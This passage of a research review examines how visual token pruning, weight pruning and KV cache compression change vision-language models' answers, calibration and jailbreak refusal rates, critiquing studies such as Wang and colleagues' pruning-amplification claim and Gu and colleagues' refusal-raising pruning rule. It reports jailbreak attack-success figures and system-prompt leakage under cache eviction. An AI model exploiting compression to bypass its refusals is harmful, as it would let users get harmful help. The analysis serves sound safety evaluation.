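The study gives no rule for when two answers count as the same. If "sofa" and "couch" count as different, the divergence ratio includes changes that no user would care about. This problem affects the negative divergence ratio less, because rewording an answer usually doesn't change its score.

Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem. On POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is present in an image, FastV changed 5.22% of LLaVA-1.5's answers. Changes from right to wrong made up 3.82% of all answers and clearly outnumbered changes from wrong to right.

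In a medical test, the team applied three methods to LLaVA-Med, a version of LLaVA for biomedical images, using VQA-RAD, a set of 2,248 questions about radiology images. VisionZip changed 29.85% of the answers and turned 5.12% from right to wrong, while the overall score fell by only 0.15 points. PyramidDrop changed 26.20% and turned 4.54% from right to wrong. But 949 of the questions call for open-ended answers, which the team scored by the share of the reference answer's words they contained. And 8-bit quantization, which changed only 4.71% of LLaVA-1.5's answers on the general benchmarks, changed 25.80% on VQA-RAD. Much of this divergence may therefore be rephrasing, which probably matters more here than in the team's other tests.

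Sun and colleagues' benchmarks test ordinary visual skills, not refusals or other responses to harmful requests. But their results show that a stable accuracy score is poor evidence that any particular behaviour has survived compression. Evaluators could count flips among refusals in the same way, and an attacker could alter an image to cause a right-to-wrong change.

### Noisy inputs

Real photographs are often blurred and real questions misspelled, so the team repeated the GQA and VQAv2 tests with altered inputs. They used 96 settings for image damage, such as noise, fog and compression artefacts, and 87 for text changes, such as typos and paraphrases. The original and accelerated models received the same altered inputs.

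The team concludes that damaged images and altered questions generally make the instability worse, but the effect was modest for most token-reduction methods. For methods other than HiRED, damaged images raised LLaVA-1.5's divergence ratio by 0.4 to 2.1 points. Altered questions raised it by 1.1 to 2.9 points on VQAv2, but on GQA it stayed about the same or fell.

Altering the questions also lowered FastV's negative divergence ratio on GQA, from 4.41% to 2.76%. The ratio fell mainly because the full model had fewer right answers to lose. It answered about 41% of the altered questions correctly, down from 62% of the originals. FastV lost about 7% of the full model's right answers on both the original and the altered questions.

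HiRED's much larger figures, including 47.06% of answers changed on GQA when the questions were altered, are probably a mistake. The paper's appendix lists the same HiRED accuracy, 61.226%, for the original and the altered questions, while every other method's accuracy fell to about 40%. The 47.06% may come from comparing HiRED's answers to the original questions with the full model's answers to the altered ones.

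### Confident mistakes

A changed answer does less harm if the model also becomes less confident, because a service can send uncertain answers to a person or a larger model. This depends on calibration, the match between confidence and correctness. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right. *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pruning disturbs this match, using nine token-selection methods and five models from the LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL families.

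Their main measure, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into 15 bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{15} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin *b*, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are their accuracy and mean confidence. On POPE, with 64 of 576 visual tokens kept, the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B depended heavily on the selection method:

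| Selection | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 87.0% | 0.040 |
| CDPruner (variety, weighted by the question) | 88.0% | 0.007 |
| DivPrune (variety) | 86.6% | 0.009 |
| VisionZip (encoder attention) | 80.7% | 0.075 |
| FastV (language-model attention) | 71.1% | 0.214 |

Under FastV, 24% of the answers that the model gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, compared with 5.7% without pruning. FastV changed the full model's answer on 21% of the questions, while the methods that select tokens for variety or coverage of the image changed it on 5% to 7%. The questions were yes-or-no, so these changes cannot be differences in wording. FastV had looked like the most stable method in the earlier study, where it kept half the tokens.

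The errors occurred because pruning removed the visual evidence needed to answer. In one picture, a bus fills much of the frame, but selection by encoder attention kept tokens covering only 3% of its area. The model then answered, with 96% confidence, that there was no bus. Across seven selection methods at 64 or 128 tokens, pruning removed all the tokens for the object in question in 4,557 cases. The full model answered 59% of these correctly and the pruned models 17%, yet average confidence was almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.82. The pruned model receives no signal that anything is missing, so it answers as if the remaining tokens were the whole picture.

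Tan and colleagues confirmed this explanation using questions where FastV had removed all of the object's tokens. When they replaced up to eight of the kept tokens with tokens from the object, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 64.6%, close to the full model's 68.1%. Replacing the same tokens with others from elsewhere in the image left accuracy at 5.2%. The study used everyday objects, but the mechanism gives no reason to expect different results for weapons or injuries. A moderation system that asks a pruned model whether a picture contains a knife could receive a confident "no" because pruning removed the knife's tokens.

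Good calibration on POPE carried over only partly to open-ended questions. On GQA with 64 tokens, every selection method had a higher calibration error than the full model, though the variety and coverage methods came closest to it.

Confidence can still help when the selection method rarely discards the relevant evidence. The team had LLaVA-1.5-7B answer each POPE question with 64 tokens first, and again with all tokens if its confidence was low. They set the threshold so that no more than 2% of answers, on average, would differ from the full model's. Coverage-based selection met this target while processing 36% as many input tokens as the full model. FastV needed 105%, so not pruning would have used fewer tokens.

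### Refusals after other efficiency changes

Researchers have measured refusals directly for other ways of making models more efficient, and there too safety can fall much further than general performance. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studied weight pruning, which sets some of the model's weights to zero and leaves the visual tokens alone. Removing half the weights with a method called Wanda raised the attack success rate in all six vision-language models tested. For Qwen2.5-VL it rose from 1.88% to 14.47%, while the average score on two general benchmarks fell only from 90.76 to 88.56. Another method, SparseGPT, raised the attack success rate only to 3.10%. Restoring a tiny fraction of the removed weights, chosen for their importance to safety, recovered 27% of the safety lost under Wanda.

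Quantizing the key-value cache, where a language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, can have a similar effect. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested text models and counted how many of the original refusals turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. One Qwen model began to fail at 6 bits, and Gemma-2-9B only at 2 bits. Demographic bias seems to follow a different pattern. Kirsten, Habernal and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs*, found that cache quantization mostly left it unchanged, while 4-bit weight quantization made one model, but not two others, much more likely to agree with stereotypes.

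Cache eviction is the method most similar to visual token pruning, because it deletes the entries for whole tokens. *No Token Left Behind* (2024) warned that this could remove safety instructions from the system prompt. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested a related case, in which the system prompt contained both a task instruction and an order not to reveal the prompt. Under eviction, models often kept following the task instruction but revealed the prompt when asked. Several eviction methods had deleted far more of the secrecy order than of the task instruction. Visual token pruning leaves the system prompt intact, so it cannot cause this failure, but it could remove a warning written in an image.

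Eviction does not always make jailbreaks easier. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) found that it raised attack success on Llama-3.1-8B, but *When Efficiency Meets Safety* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that cache compression can block some attacks and strengthen others.

Some apparent losses of safety are only changes of wording. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, gave the text model Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after a long stretch of filler text, and evicted 70% of the cache. The refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by keyword search, but went from 99.0% to 99.5% when measured by a trained classifier. Human review of 56 answers on which the two methods disagreed supported the classifier in 53 cases. The model was still refusing, but without the stock phrases that the keyword search looked for. On a second set of 200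 requests, the rate measured by the classifier also fell, from 97.0% to 92.5%, so some of the loss in that test was real.

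## Eight compression methods tested on jailbreak benchmarks

If compression changes many individual answers while average accuracy holds steady, it may also change some refusals. Wang and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B by running eight compression methods on three jailbreak benchmarks (MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K) and four tests of ordinary ability. The attacks were standard benchmark items, not inputs designed to exploit pruning.

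Six of the eight methods select which visual tokens to keep, and the team set each of them to remove 75%. TRIM, SparseVLM and FitPrune choose tokens by their relevance to the user's text, while HiPrune, FasterVLM and PruMerge use only the image. The other two methods use learned queries. MQT-LLaVA passes about four visual tokens to the language model, and LLaVA-Mini passes one. As a control, the team removed 75% of the tokens at random.

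In the table, attack success is the average over the three jailbreak benchmarks. Utility is the average over MMBench, MM-Vet, LLaVA-Bench and ScienceQA.

| Method | Type | Tokens removed | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tokens | None | 0% | 54.01% | 64.46 |
| Random | Control | 75% | 52.73% | 63.02 |
| TRIM | Text-guided | 75% | 62.33% | 63.84 |
| SparseVLM | Text-guided | 75% | 62.73% | 61.78 |
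| FitPrune | Text-guided | 75% | 63.14% | 64.26 |
| HiPrune | Vision-centric | 75% | 59.83% | 63.25 |
| PruMerge | Vision-centric | 75% | 61.88% | 61.06 |
| FasterVLM | Vision-centric | 75% | 63.22% | 64.28 |
| MQT-LLaVA | Learned queries | 99.3% | 46.84% | 57.45 |
| LLaVA-Mini | Learned queries | 99.8% | 31.98% | 64.60 |

All six selective methods raised attack success, by 5.8 to 9.2 percentage points. Random pruning lowered it slightly, and both learned-query models had much lower attack success than the full-token model.

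The team also gives separate results for each benchmark, for five of the selective methods:

| Method | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tokens | 59.37% | 51.60% | 51.05% |
| Random | 56.75% | 50.00% | 51.43% |
| TRIM | 65.87% | 62.20% | 58.93% |
| FitPrune | 71.43% | 61.20% | 56.79% |
| HiPrune | 69.44% | 57.20% | 52.86% |
| PruMerge | 70.04% | 60.60% | 55.00% |
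| FasterVLM | 72.02% | 63.00% | 54.64% |

The average increase was about 10 points on MM-SafetyBench and 9 on FigStep, where much of the harmful request is in the image. It was under 5 points on JailBreakV-28K, which relies more on jailbreak prompts written for text models. This is what one would expect if pruning changes how the model handles harmful content in the image.

The paper doesn't state how many questions the team used, but the percentages suggest the numbers. Nearly all the MM-SafetyBench results are multiples of 1/504, the FigStep results of 1/500 and the JailBreakV-28K results of 1/280. With samples of this size, a difference of about 4 points between two averages across the three benchmarks is unlikely to be due to chance, and all six increases are larger.

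The selective methods differ by at most 3.4 points, which could be chance. The evidence doesn't favour either text-guided pruning or pruning without the text. The team says that text-guided pruning did the most damage on average, but the two groups average 62.7% and 61.6%, and FasterVLM, which doesn't use the text, has the highest single rate.

Two of the full-token results, 59.37% and 51.05%, don't fit the apparent sample sizes. They may contain small errors or come from a larger set of questions. The random-pruning results do fit, so they provide a second baseline. The selective methods exceed it by 7 to 10 points.

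### Stable utility scores

FasterVLM had the highest attack success rate. With it, the model complied with about nine more harmful requests per hundred but lost only 0.18 points of utility, so an engineer who checked only the utility score would see no reason to reject it.

Even utility changed on individual benchmarks, though the changes almost cancel out in the average. FasterVLM lowered the MMBench score by 2.1 points and the ScienceQA score by 1.6, but raised the MM-Vet score by 2.9.

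Wang and colleagues report a similar pattern across pruning ratios. Attack success rose substantially as pruning increased from 0% to 80%, while utility stayed stable. Above 95% pruning, both fell by about 40%, which they attribute to severe loss of information. They conclude that reduced ability does not explain the loss of safety at moderate ratios.

The utility tests are not sensitive enough to establish this. Hu, Dou and colleagues (2024) introduced MQT-LLaVA in *Matryoshka Query Transformer for Large Vision-Language Models* and found that cutting its visual tokens from 256 to 2 lowered its ScienceQA score only from 67.6 to 65.0. A model can evidently answer most of those questions with very little of the image. LLaVA-Bench also seems insensitive to pruning, since LLaVA-1.5 scored slightly higher after Wang's team removed three quarters of its visual tokens at random. A pruned model could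 become somewhat worse at recognising a dangerous object without much change in either score.

### The proposed mechanism

Wang and colleagues call their explanation "Pruning-Induced Malicious Amplification". Selective methods mostly discard background tokens. Because attention weights sum to one, the attention those tokens had received moves to the remaining ones, which in a jailbreak image often show the harmful object or words. According to the team, the background had acted as a buffer, and without it the harmful content dominates the answer.

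The team expresses this as a ratio. It divides the visual tokens into a harmful set *M* and a benign set *B*, and adds up the exponentials of the attention scores in each:

$$S = \sum_{j \in M} \exp(q \cdot k_j) \qquad N = \sum_{m \in B} \exp(q \cdot k_m) \qquad \rho = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

As before, *q* is the query vector and each *k* is a key vector. *ρ* is the share of attention to the image that goes to the harmful tokens.

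Suppose a photograph shows a weapon on a table in a large room, with invented values of *S* = 30 and *N* = 70. The harmful share is 30/100, or 0.30. If pruning keeps every weapon token but reduces the background to *N* = 10, the share rises to 30/40, or 0.75, although each weapon token's attention score hasn't changed. If random pruning instead keeps a quarter of everything, *S* becomes 7.5 and *N* becomes 17.5, and the share is still 0.30.

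The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't explain why more attention to a weapon should make the model comply. It could equally help the model recognise the danger and refuse. The explanation therefore assumes that harmful visual content does more to help LLaVA-1.5 carry out a request than to trigger a refusal. That is plausible for a model with little safety training on images, but may not hold for one that has learned to refuse harmful pictures.

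### Random pruning from 50% to 99%

The formula predicts that random pruning should leave safety roughly unchanged. If each token has the same probability *p* of surviving, the expected values of *S* and *N* become *pS* and *pN*, and *p* cancels out of the ratio. Wang's team tested this prediction on MM-SafetyBench:

| Tokens removed at random | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59.37% |
| 50% | 60.12% |
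| 60% | 59.13% |
| 70% | 58.33% |
| 80% | 55.56% |
| 90% | 52.18% |
| 95% | 43.65% |
| 99% | 34.92% |

The attack success rate changes little up to 70% pruning and then falls. The cancellation holds only on average, and when few tokens remain, the result for a single image depends heavily on chance. At 99% pruning, about six of the 576 tokens remain. If the harmful content covered 50 tokens, there would be a 58% chance of losing all of them. The attack success rate is probably low at this level because the model no longer receives the visual content the attacker is asking about.

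The random-removal control is the strongest evidence in the study. At the same 75% pruning ratio, all six selective methods raised attack success, while random removal slightly lowered it. The number of tokens removed therefore cannot explain the increase, so the choice of tokens must matter.

Attention may not be the reason, because selective methods also preserve the harmful object or writing better than random removal does, which helps the model carry out the request. Random pruning could also weaken refusals while making the attack harder to read, and these effects could offset each other, leaving the total about the same for a reason unrelated to *ρ*.

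### Changing attention without changing the tokens

To test the role of attention more directly, the team kept the tokens TRIM selected and changed how evenly the model attended to them. It divided the image tokens' attention scores by a temperature *τ* before the softmax. A higher temperature makes the weights more equal. For example, two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 have weights of 0.88 and 0.12 at *τ* = 1, but 0.73 and 0.27 at *τ* = 2.

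When the team lowered *τ* from 1.9 to its normal value of 1.0, attention became more concentrated and attack success on MM-SafetyBench rose from about 58% to 65%. The tokens were the same throughout, so differences in visual input cannot explain the change. This makes the experiment more informative than comparing pruning methods.

But the higher temperatures may also have damaged the model. Its ScienceQA accuracy ranged from 60% to 69%, which the team describes as relatively stable. TRIM scores 69.46% at the normal temperature, so the lowest score must come from a higher temperature. A loss of nine points is large for this benchmark, given that MQT-LLaVA lost fewer than three when Hu's team cut it to two visual tokens. Attack success may therefore have fallen at high temperatures partly because the model had become worse at following instructions in general.

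Changing the temperature can also shift attention between image and text. Dividing positive image scores by 1.9 reduces their exponentials, so the image receives a smaller share of attention unless the experimenter corrects for it. The team says it left the attention to text unchanged, but does not report the image's total attention. A cleaner experiment would keep that total fixed and vary only its distribution within the image.

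### Entropy and attack success

The team measured concentration with attention entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$$

where *K* is the number of visual tokens that remain and the weights *α* sum to one within the image. Entropy is low when a few tokens receive most of the attention. If the logarithm is natural, *e* to the power *H* gives the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy. The third column below shows this number.

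| Method | Entropy | Equivalent number of tokens | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tokens | 3.39 | 30 | 54.01% |
| Random | 3.20 | 25 | 52.73% |
| HiPrune | 2.79 | 16 | 59.83% |
| FasterVLM | 2.74 | 15 | 63.22% |
| SparseVLM | 2.64 | 14 | 62.73% |
| PruMerge | 2.51 | 12 | 61.88% |
| TRIM | 2.31 | 10 | 62.33% |
| FitPrune | 2.21 | 9 | 63.14% |

Wang and colleagues describe a clear negative correlation between entropy and attack success rate, and the coefficient across all eight rows is −0.88. Almost all of this correlation comes from the gap between the six selective methods and the other two rows. The coefficient is −0.45 among the selective methods alone, and 0.12 if HiPrune is also excluded. HiPrune and FasterVLM have nearly the same entropy, yet they have the lowest and highest attack success rates of the six.

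Entropy thus separates selective pruning from random pruning but barely predicts how the selective methods rank by attack success rate. The selective methods' rates differ so little that any ordering would be hard to detect, so the weak correlation doesn't refute the explanation. But with such a weak correlation, the table provides little more evidence than a comparison of two groups, which could differ in many other ways.

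Entropy also doesn't depend on what the tokens show. It would fall just as much if attention concentrated on a harmless dog as on a weapon. The team's theory uses *ρ*, the harmful share. Measuring *ρ* would require someone to mark the harmful tokens in real images, and the paper reports no such measurement.

### Removing the foreground or the background

In another test, the team removed either the foreground or the background of MM-SafetyBench images. It reports these results alongside ScienceQA accuracy:

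| Removed | Attack success | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.37% | 69.56% |
| Foreground | 50.00% | 65.25% |
| Background | 65.87% | 69.46% |

The background result is most likely the TRIM run under another name, on the reasoning that TRIM removes background. Its figures, 65.87% and 69.46%, are identical to TRIM's on these two benchmarks, and two matches to the second decimal place are unlikely to be a coincidence. The paper also gives no procedure for separating foreground from background. If the row is the TRIM run, it adds no evidence for the buffer explanation beyond the main results, though the same result from a separate experiment would be good evidence.

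The foreground row doesn't match any pruning method on both measures and may be a separate test. It supports the modest claim that the attacks depend on prominent parts of the image. Removing those parts lowers attack success by 9 points, but also ScienceQA accuracy by 4. Under any explanation, an attack would work less well if the model couldn't see it.

### The missing text tokens

The formula for *ρ* covers only visual tokens. Wang and colleagues leave out the text for simplicity and say that including it would not change their core conclusion. In LLaVA-1.5, though, the text often receives most of the attention. In *LLaVA-Mini*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured attention in several LLaVA models and found that over 80% of it goes to instruction tokens in the deeper layers.

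Adding a text term *T* to the denominator gives the harmful tokens' share of all attention, *S*/(*S* + *N* + *T*). In the invented example, *T* = 400 would give the text 80% of the attention before pruning:

| | *S* | *N* | *T* | Share of attention to the image | Share of all attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tokens | 30 | 70 | 400 | 30% | 6.0% |
| Background pruned | 30 | 10 | 400 | 75% | 6.8% |
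| Random quarter kept | 7.5 | 17.5 | 400 | 30% | 1.8% |

Selective pruning still increases attention to the harmful tokens, as the team says, but by much less. The change would be larger in the first few layers, where the image receives more of the attention.

Random pruning is a bigger problem for the theory. Once the formula includes text, random pruning lowers the harmful share for any positive value of *T*, because it removes image tokens but not text tokens. Yet attack success hardly changed when the team removed up to 70% of the tokens at random. So either the total attention to harmful tokens has little effect on compliance, or the balance *within* the image matters for some reason that the softmax arithmetic doesn't explain.

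The text also contains part of the attack. Pruning the background raises the attention weights of the user's words and the system prompt by the same proportion as those of the harmful image tokens. The team's own defence, Safety-Aware Pruning, lowered attack success much further when it covered text tokens as well as image tokens, which suggests the text played a large role in these jailbreaks.

### Why the learned-query models complied less

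LLaVA-Mini complied with 31.98% of the attacks and kept the utility of LLaVA-1.5. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its learned queries, which blend harmful and benign parts of the image into the same vectors and so keep attention balanced. In their example attention map for one image, LLaVA-Mini's attention is spread across the whole picture, while TRIM's falls on a few foreground tokens.

The team's entropy measure cannot support this explanation. When only one visual token reaches the language model, its weight within the image is 1, so the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value. With four tokens, as in MQT-LLaVA, the maximum entropy is 1.39, well below that of every selective method. If low entropy inside the language model caused jailbreaks, these two models should have been the least safe. Any balance must arise earlier, when the queries process the full image, and the team reports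 no entropy for that stage.

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the models differ in training as well as compression. TRIM and FasterVLM work on a finished LLaVA-1.5 without changing its weights, but MQT-LLaVA and LLaVA-Mini were trained separately. For MQT-LLaVA, Hu and colleagues trained a new query module and then fine-tuned it together with the language model. For LLaVA-Mini, Zhang and colleagues trained everything except the image encoder during instruction tuning. Fine-tuning can change how readily a model refuses, even without compression.

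LLaVA-Mini may even have a different language model from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses Vicuna. The checkpoint that Zhang and colleagues link to in their paper has "llama-3.1-8b" in its name, and Llama 3.1 is newer than Vicuna. Wang and colleagues don't say which version they tested. If they tested the linked one, its lower attack success rate could come largely from Llama 3.1's safety training.

LLaVA-Mini also mixes information from the whole image into the text tokens before the language model starts, so its result is weak evidence of how safe a model would be if it really lost 99.8% of an image.

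MQT-LLaVA is closer to the original model, since it uses Vicuna and the LLaVA training data, but it gets much less information from the image. In Hu and colleagues' tests, reducing it from 256 tokens to 4 lowered its score on VQAv2, a general set of questions about images, from 76.8 to 64.1, and its MM-Vet score from 29.8 to 20.2. A model this impaired may fail to read a harmful instruction written in a picture, which alone would lower its attack success rate.

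Wang and colleagues report only one setting. A researcher could settle the question by running the same attacks on the same model at 256, 64, 16 and 4 tokens, which would vary the compression without changing the weights.

Training could also affect the result for one of the selective methods, TRIM. Wang's team obtained an MMBench score of 66.92 with it, much closer to the score that TRIM's creators reported with fine-tuning than to the one without. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the team used the fine-tuned version. If so, pruning may not be the only cause of TRIM's higher attack success rate. The main finding doesn't depend on TRIM, because the other selective methods also raised the rate, but the temperature experiment does depend on it.

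### What counted as a successful attack

All three benchmarks used automated judges. Random variation in their verdicts was probably small, since the standard deviation over five runs with TRIM and Safety-Aware Pruning together was at most 0.7 points. Repeated runs would not reveal a consistent bias, however, such as a tendency to count vague answers as harmful.

In one jailbreak example from the paper, the user's text asks for detailed steps to perform an activity shown in the image. With TRIM, the model's answer begins "To develop a product like the one in the image" and recommends research, concept development, prototyping and testing. With Safety-Aware Pruning added, the model refuses and mentions military combat vehicles and weapon systems.

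The first answer is not a refusal, but the quoted parts don't mention a weapon or contain anything that would help someone build one. The pruned model may have failed to recognise what the picture showed and given advice that would suit any product. That would be almost the opposite of amplification, because the harmful content would have influenced the answer too little to trigger a refusal.

One example cannot show how common this is. But if many of the new "successes" are like this, pruning has mainly weakened the model's recognition, and it helps attackers less in practice than the nine-point rise suggests. Researchers could check by asking the pruned model to name the object or read out the phrase before giving it the harmful request. They could also have people grade how useful the answers are.

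Another option is to measure refusal without judging whole answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the scores a model gives to refusal words such as "Sorry" and compliance words such as "Sure". Applied to pruned models, this would show whether the tendency to refuse had fallen, but not whether the answers were useful.

### Newer models

LLaVA-1.5 complied with more than half of the attacks before any pruning, so its refusals were already unreliable. Many of them may have been borderline cases that a small disturbance could reverse. A model with stronger safety training might have fewer borderline refusals, or its compliance rate might rise more under pruning because it starts lower.

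Current models can start from a much lower compliance rate. In *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B complied with 2.8% to 3.8% of FigStep items over three runs, compared with 51.6% for LLaVA-1.5 in Wang's study, partly because its judge was stricter and counted only answers with the highest possible harm score. The starting rate still matters, because a nine-point increase from 3% would quadruple the number of successful attacks, while the same increase from 54% would add about a sixth. Qwen3-VL-8B complied with 29% to 31% of the items in another attack set, MML-WR, so that set would be a better test of whether pruning weakens its refusals.

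Research on text models offers some indirect support for the finding. Ni and Lao report that jailbreaks rose after cache eviction and that the damage grew with the amount of compression. They attribute the rise to the rule for choosing which tokens to keep, as Wang and colleagues do for images.

No one seems to have fully replicated Wang's experiment on newer vision-language models. *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* comes closest, covering LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL but none of the six selective methods Wang tested. On MM-SafetyBench, existing compression methods left the share of harmless answers unchanged or raised it by up to 4 percentage points, but on SafeBench, FastV reduced Qwen2.5-VL's refusals from 19% to zero.

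## A pruning rule that raised refusal rates

In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues conclude that deleting visual tokens that match the text poorly strengthens refusal, whereas Wang and colleagues concluded that selective pruning weakens it. Gu, Cui and colleagues argue that the language model handles these tokens unpredictably because they are unfamiliar input. They call their rule out-of-distribution visual token pruning (OOD-VTP), where "out of distribution" means unlike a model's training data.

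### How the rule scores a token

The rule uses attention inside the language model to measure how close each visual token is to the text:

1. Run the model up to a chosen layer with all its visual tokens.
2. Take the last half of the text tokens.
3. For each visual token, record the attention it receives from each of those text tokens, averaged over the layer's attention heads (parallel attention calculations). The negative of this number is the distance between the two tokens.
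4. Keep only the smallest distance for each visual token.
5. Delete the visual tokens with the largest distances and run the remaining layers.

If *a*ᵢⱼ is the attention from text token *i* to visual token *j*, and *S* is the last half of the text, the score is

$$D(v_j) = \min_{i \in S}\,(-a_{ij}) = -\max_{i \in S}\, a_{ij}$$

Because of the minus sign, the smallest distance is the highest attention. A visual token therefore survives if at least one word in the last half of the text attends to it strongly. FastV averages attention instead, which can lead to a different choice. In this invented example, only one of three visual tokens can stay:

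| Visual token | Attention from word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Gu's rule keeps A, while a rule using the mean distance would keep B. In the team's tests, using the smallest distance worked better than using the mean, and using the largest worked worst.

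The team uses later text tokens because each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the later ones contain more information from the image and the question. Using half of the text gave the best results.

On FigStep pictures, the average token distance was larger for requests that the model failed to refuse. This is only a correlation, and deleting tokens is a better test of whether those with large distances are harmful. Removing the tokens with the largest distances raised the refusal rate, removing those with the smallest distances sharply lowered it, and removing tokens at random gave a rate in between. The choice of tokens clearly affects refusals, but this doesn't prove that poor alignment with text is the reason.

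### Results on two models

Gu's team tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B on three benchmarks. One of them, SafeBench, is the set of 500 pictures of written instructions that Wang's team used and called FigStep. For each benchmark, Gu's team tried pruning ratios of 25%, 50% and 75% at every layer on a validation set, then used the best combination of layer and ratio for the main test. For Qwen2.5-VL, the best combinations were layer 13 with 75% pruning on SafeBench, layer 11 with 50% on MM-SafetyBench, and layer 2 with 75% on HADES.

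The study uses two safety measures, and higher is safer for both. The refuse-to-answer rate is the share of harmful test inputs answered with a recognisable refusal phrase such as "I am sorry". The harmless output rate is the share of answers that a judge model, GPT-5 mini, classifies as harmless. An answer counts as harmless only if it declines the request or steers towards a permitted subject, so one that misunderstands the request does not count. On 100 answers that people had also labelled, the judge matched the human labels 96% of the time and the keyword search for refusal phrases matched them 89% of the time.

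Qwen2.5-VL had these refuse-to-answer rates:

| Method | SafeBench | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tokens | 19.00% | 8.49% | 33.65% | 20.38% |
| FastV | 0.00% | 29.81% | 38.24% | 22.68% |
| PyramidDrop | 4.50% | 20.19% | 38.61% | 21.10% |
| Average pooling | 16.25% | 8.11% | 34.91% | 19.76% |
| VTW | 5.25% | 26.42% | 33.80% | 21.82% |
| Gu's rule | 31.50% | 30.00% | 39.50% | 33.67% |

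Its harmless output rates were:

| Method | SafeBench | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tokens | 20.25% | 60.75% | 38.91% | 39.97% |
| FastV | 3.50% | 72.64% | 43.34% | 39.83% |
| PyramidDrop | 7.50% | 67.55% | 42.38% | 39.14% |
| Average pooling | 16.50% | 61.51% | 39.79% | 39.27% |
| VTW | 9.75% | 45.39% | 40.90% | 32.01% |
| Gu's rule | 34.00% | 72.26% | 44.01% | 50.09% |

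VTW, short for visual token withdrawal, removes all visual tokens after a certain layer.

Gu's rule raised both averages, by 13.3 and 10.1 percentage points. On LLaVA-OneVision, it raised the refuse-to-answer rate from 15.47% to 24.43% and the harmless output rate from 26.13% to 32.76%. Average pooling, which doesn't select tokens, came close on that model, with rates of 21.30% and 31.89%.

The LLaVA-OneVision results may be slightly too favourable. SafeBench has 500 questions and HADES has 750, and the reported percentages are multiples of 1/500 and 1/750, so they probably include the questions that the team used to choose the layer. The Qwen2.5-VL percentages fit smaller test sets of about 400 and 530 questions. With 400 questions, a rise from 19% to 31.5% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

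The harmless output rate is the better guide here because the keyword-based refuse-to-answer rate exaggerates the gain on HADES. The refuse-to-answer rate rose by 21.5 points, while the harmless output rate rose by only 11.5. According to the judge, the full model was already declining most of these requests, usually without a stock phrase, so part of the 21.5-point increase is probably a change in wording. For VTW on HADES, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) found in *The VLLM Safety Paradox* that keyword search and the classifier Llama Guard agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

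### One layer for every benchmark

An operator cannot choose a different layer for each kind of attack, so the team also tested layer 14 throughout. The table shows refuse-to-answer rates:

| Model and benchmark | Full tokens | Layer 14 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, SafeBench | 19.00% | 30.50% | 31.50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MM-SafetyBench | 33.65% | 35.58% | 39.50% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, SafeBench | 16.40% | 26.40% | 30.00% |
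| LLaVA-OneVision, MM-SafetyBench | 23.33% | 25.24% | 31.43% |

The fixed layer kept most of the gain on SafeBench but only a quarter to a third of it on MM-SafetyBench. The comparison leaves out HADES, where the fixed layer would probably do worst, because the layers that worked well for Qwen2.5-VL on the HADES validation set were 1 to 12. The two-point gain on MM-SafetyBench is therefore a more realistic estimate of the benefit against an unfamiliar attack than the 13-point average.

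### The cost in reading text

Stronger pruning increased refusals but made Qwen2.5-VL worse at reading. OCRBench has 1,000 questions about text in images, and MME is a general test of perception and reasoning.

| Visual tokens removed | SafeBench refusals | OCRBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.00% | 861 | 2,295 |
| 25% | 25.50% | 855 | 2,310 |
| 50% | 29.25% | 827 | 2,306 |
| 75% | 31.50% | 753 | 2,302 |

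At 25% pruning, the model kept about half of the safety gain and lost only 6 points on OCRBench. At 75%, it lost 108 points, which would matter to anyone using the model for invoices or forms. Recognition of ordinary objects did not get worse. Average accuracy on POPE rose from 84.4% to 85.0%, while FastV lowered it to 78.6%. The rule also sped up generation from 112 to 139 tokens per second.

### Combination with a safety prompt and stronger attacks

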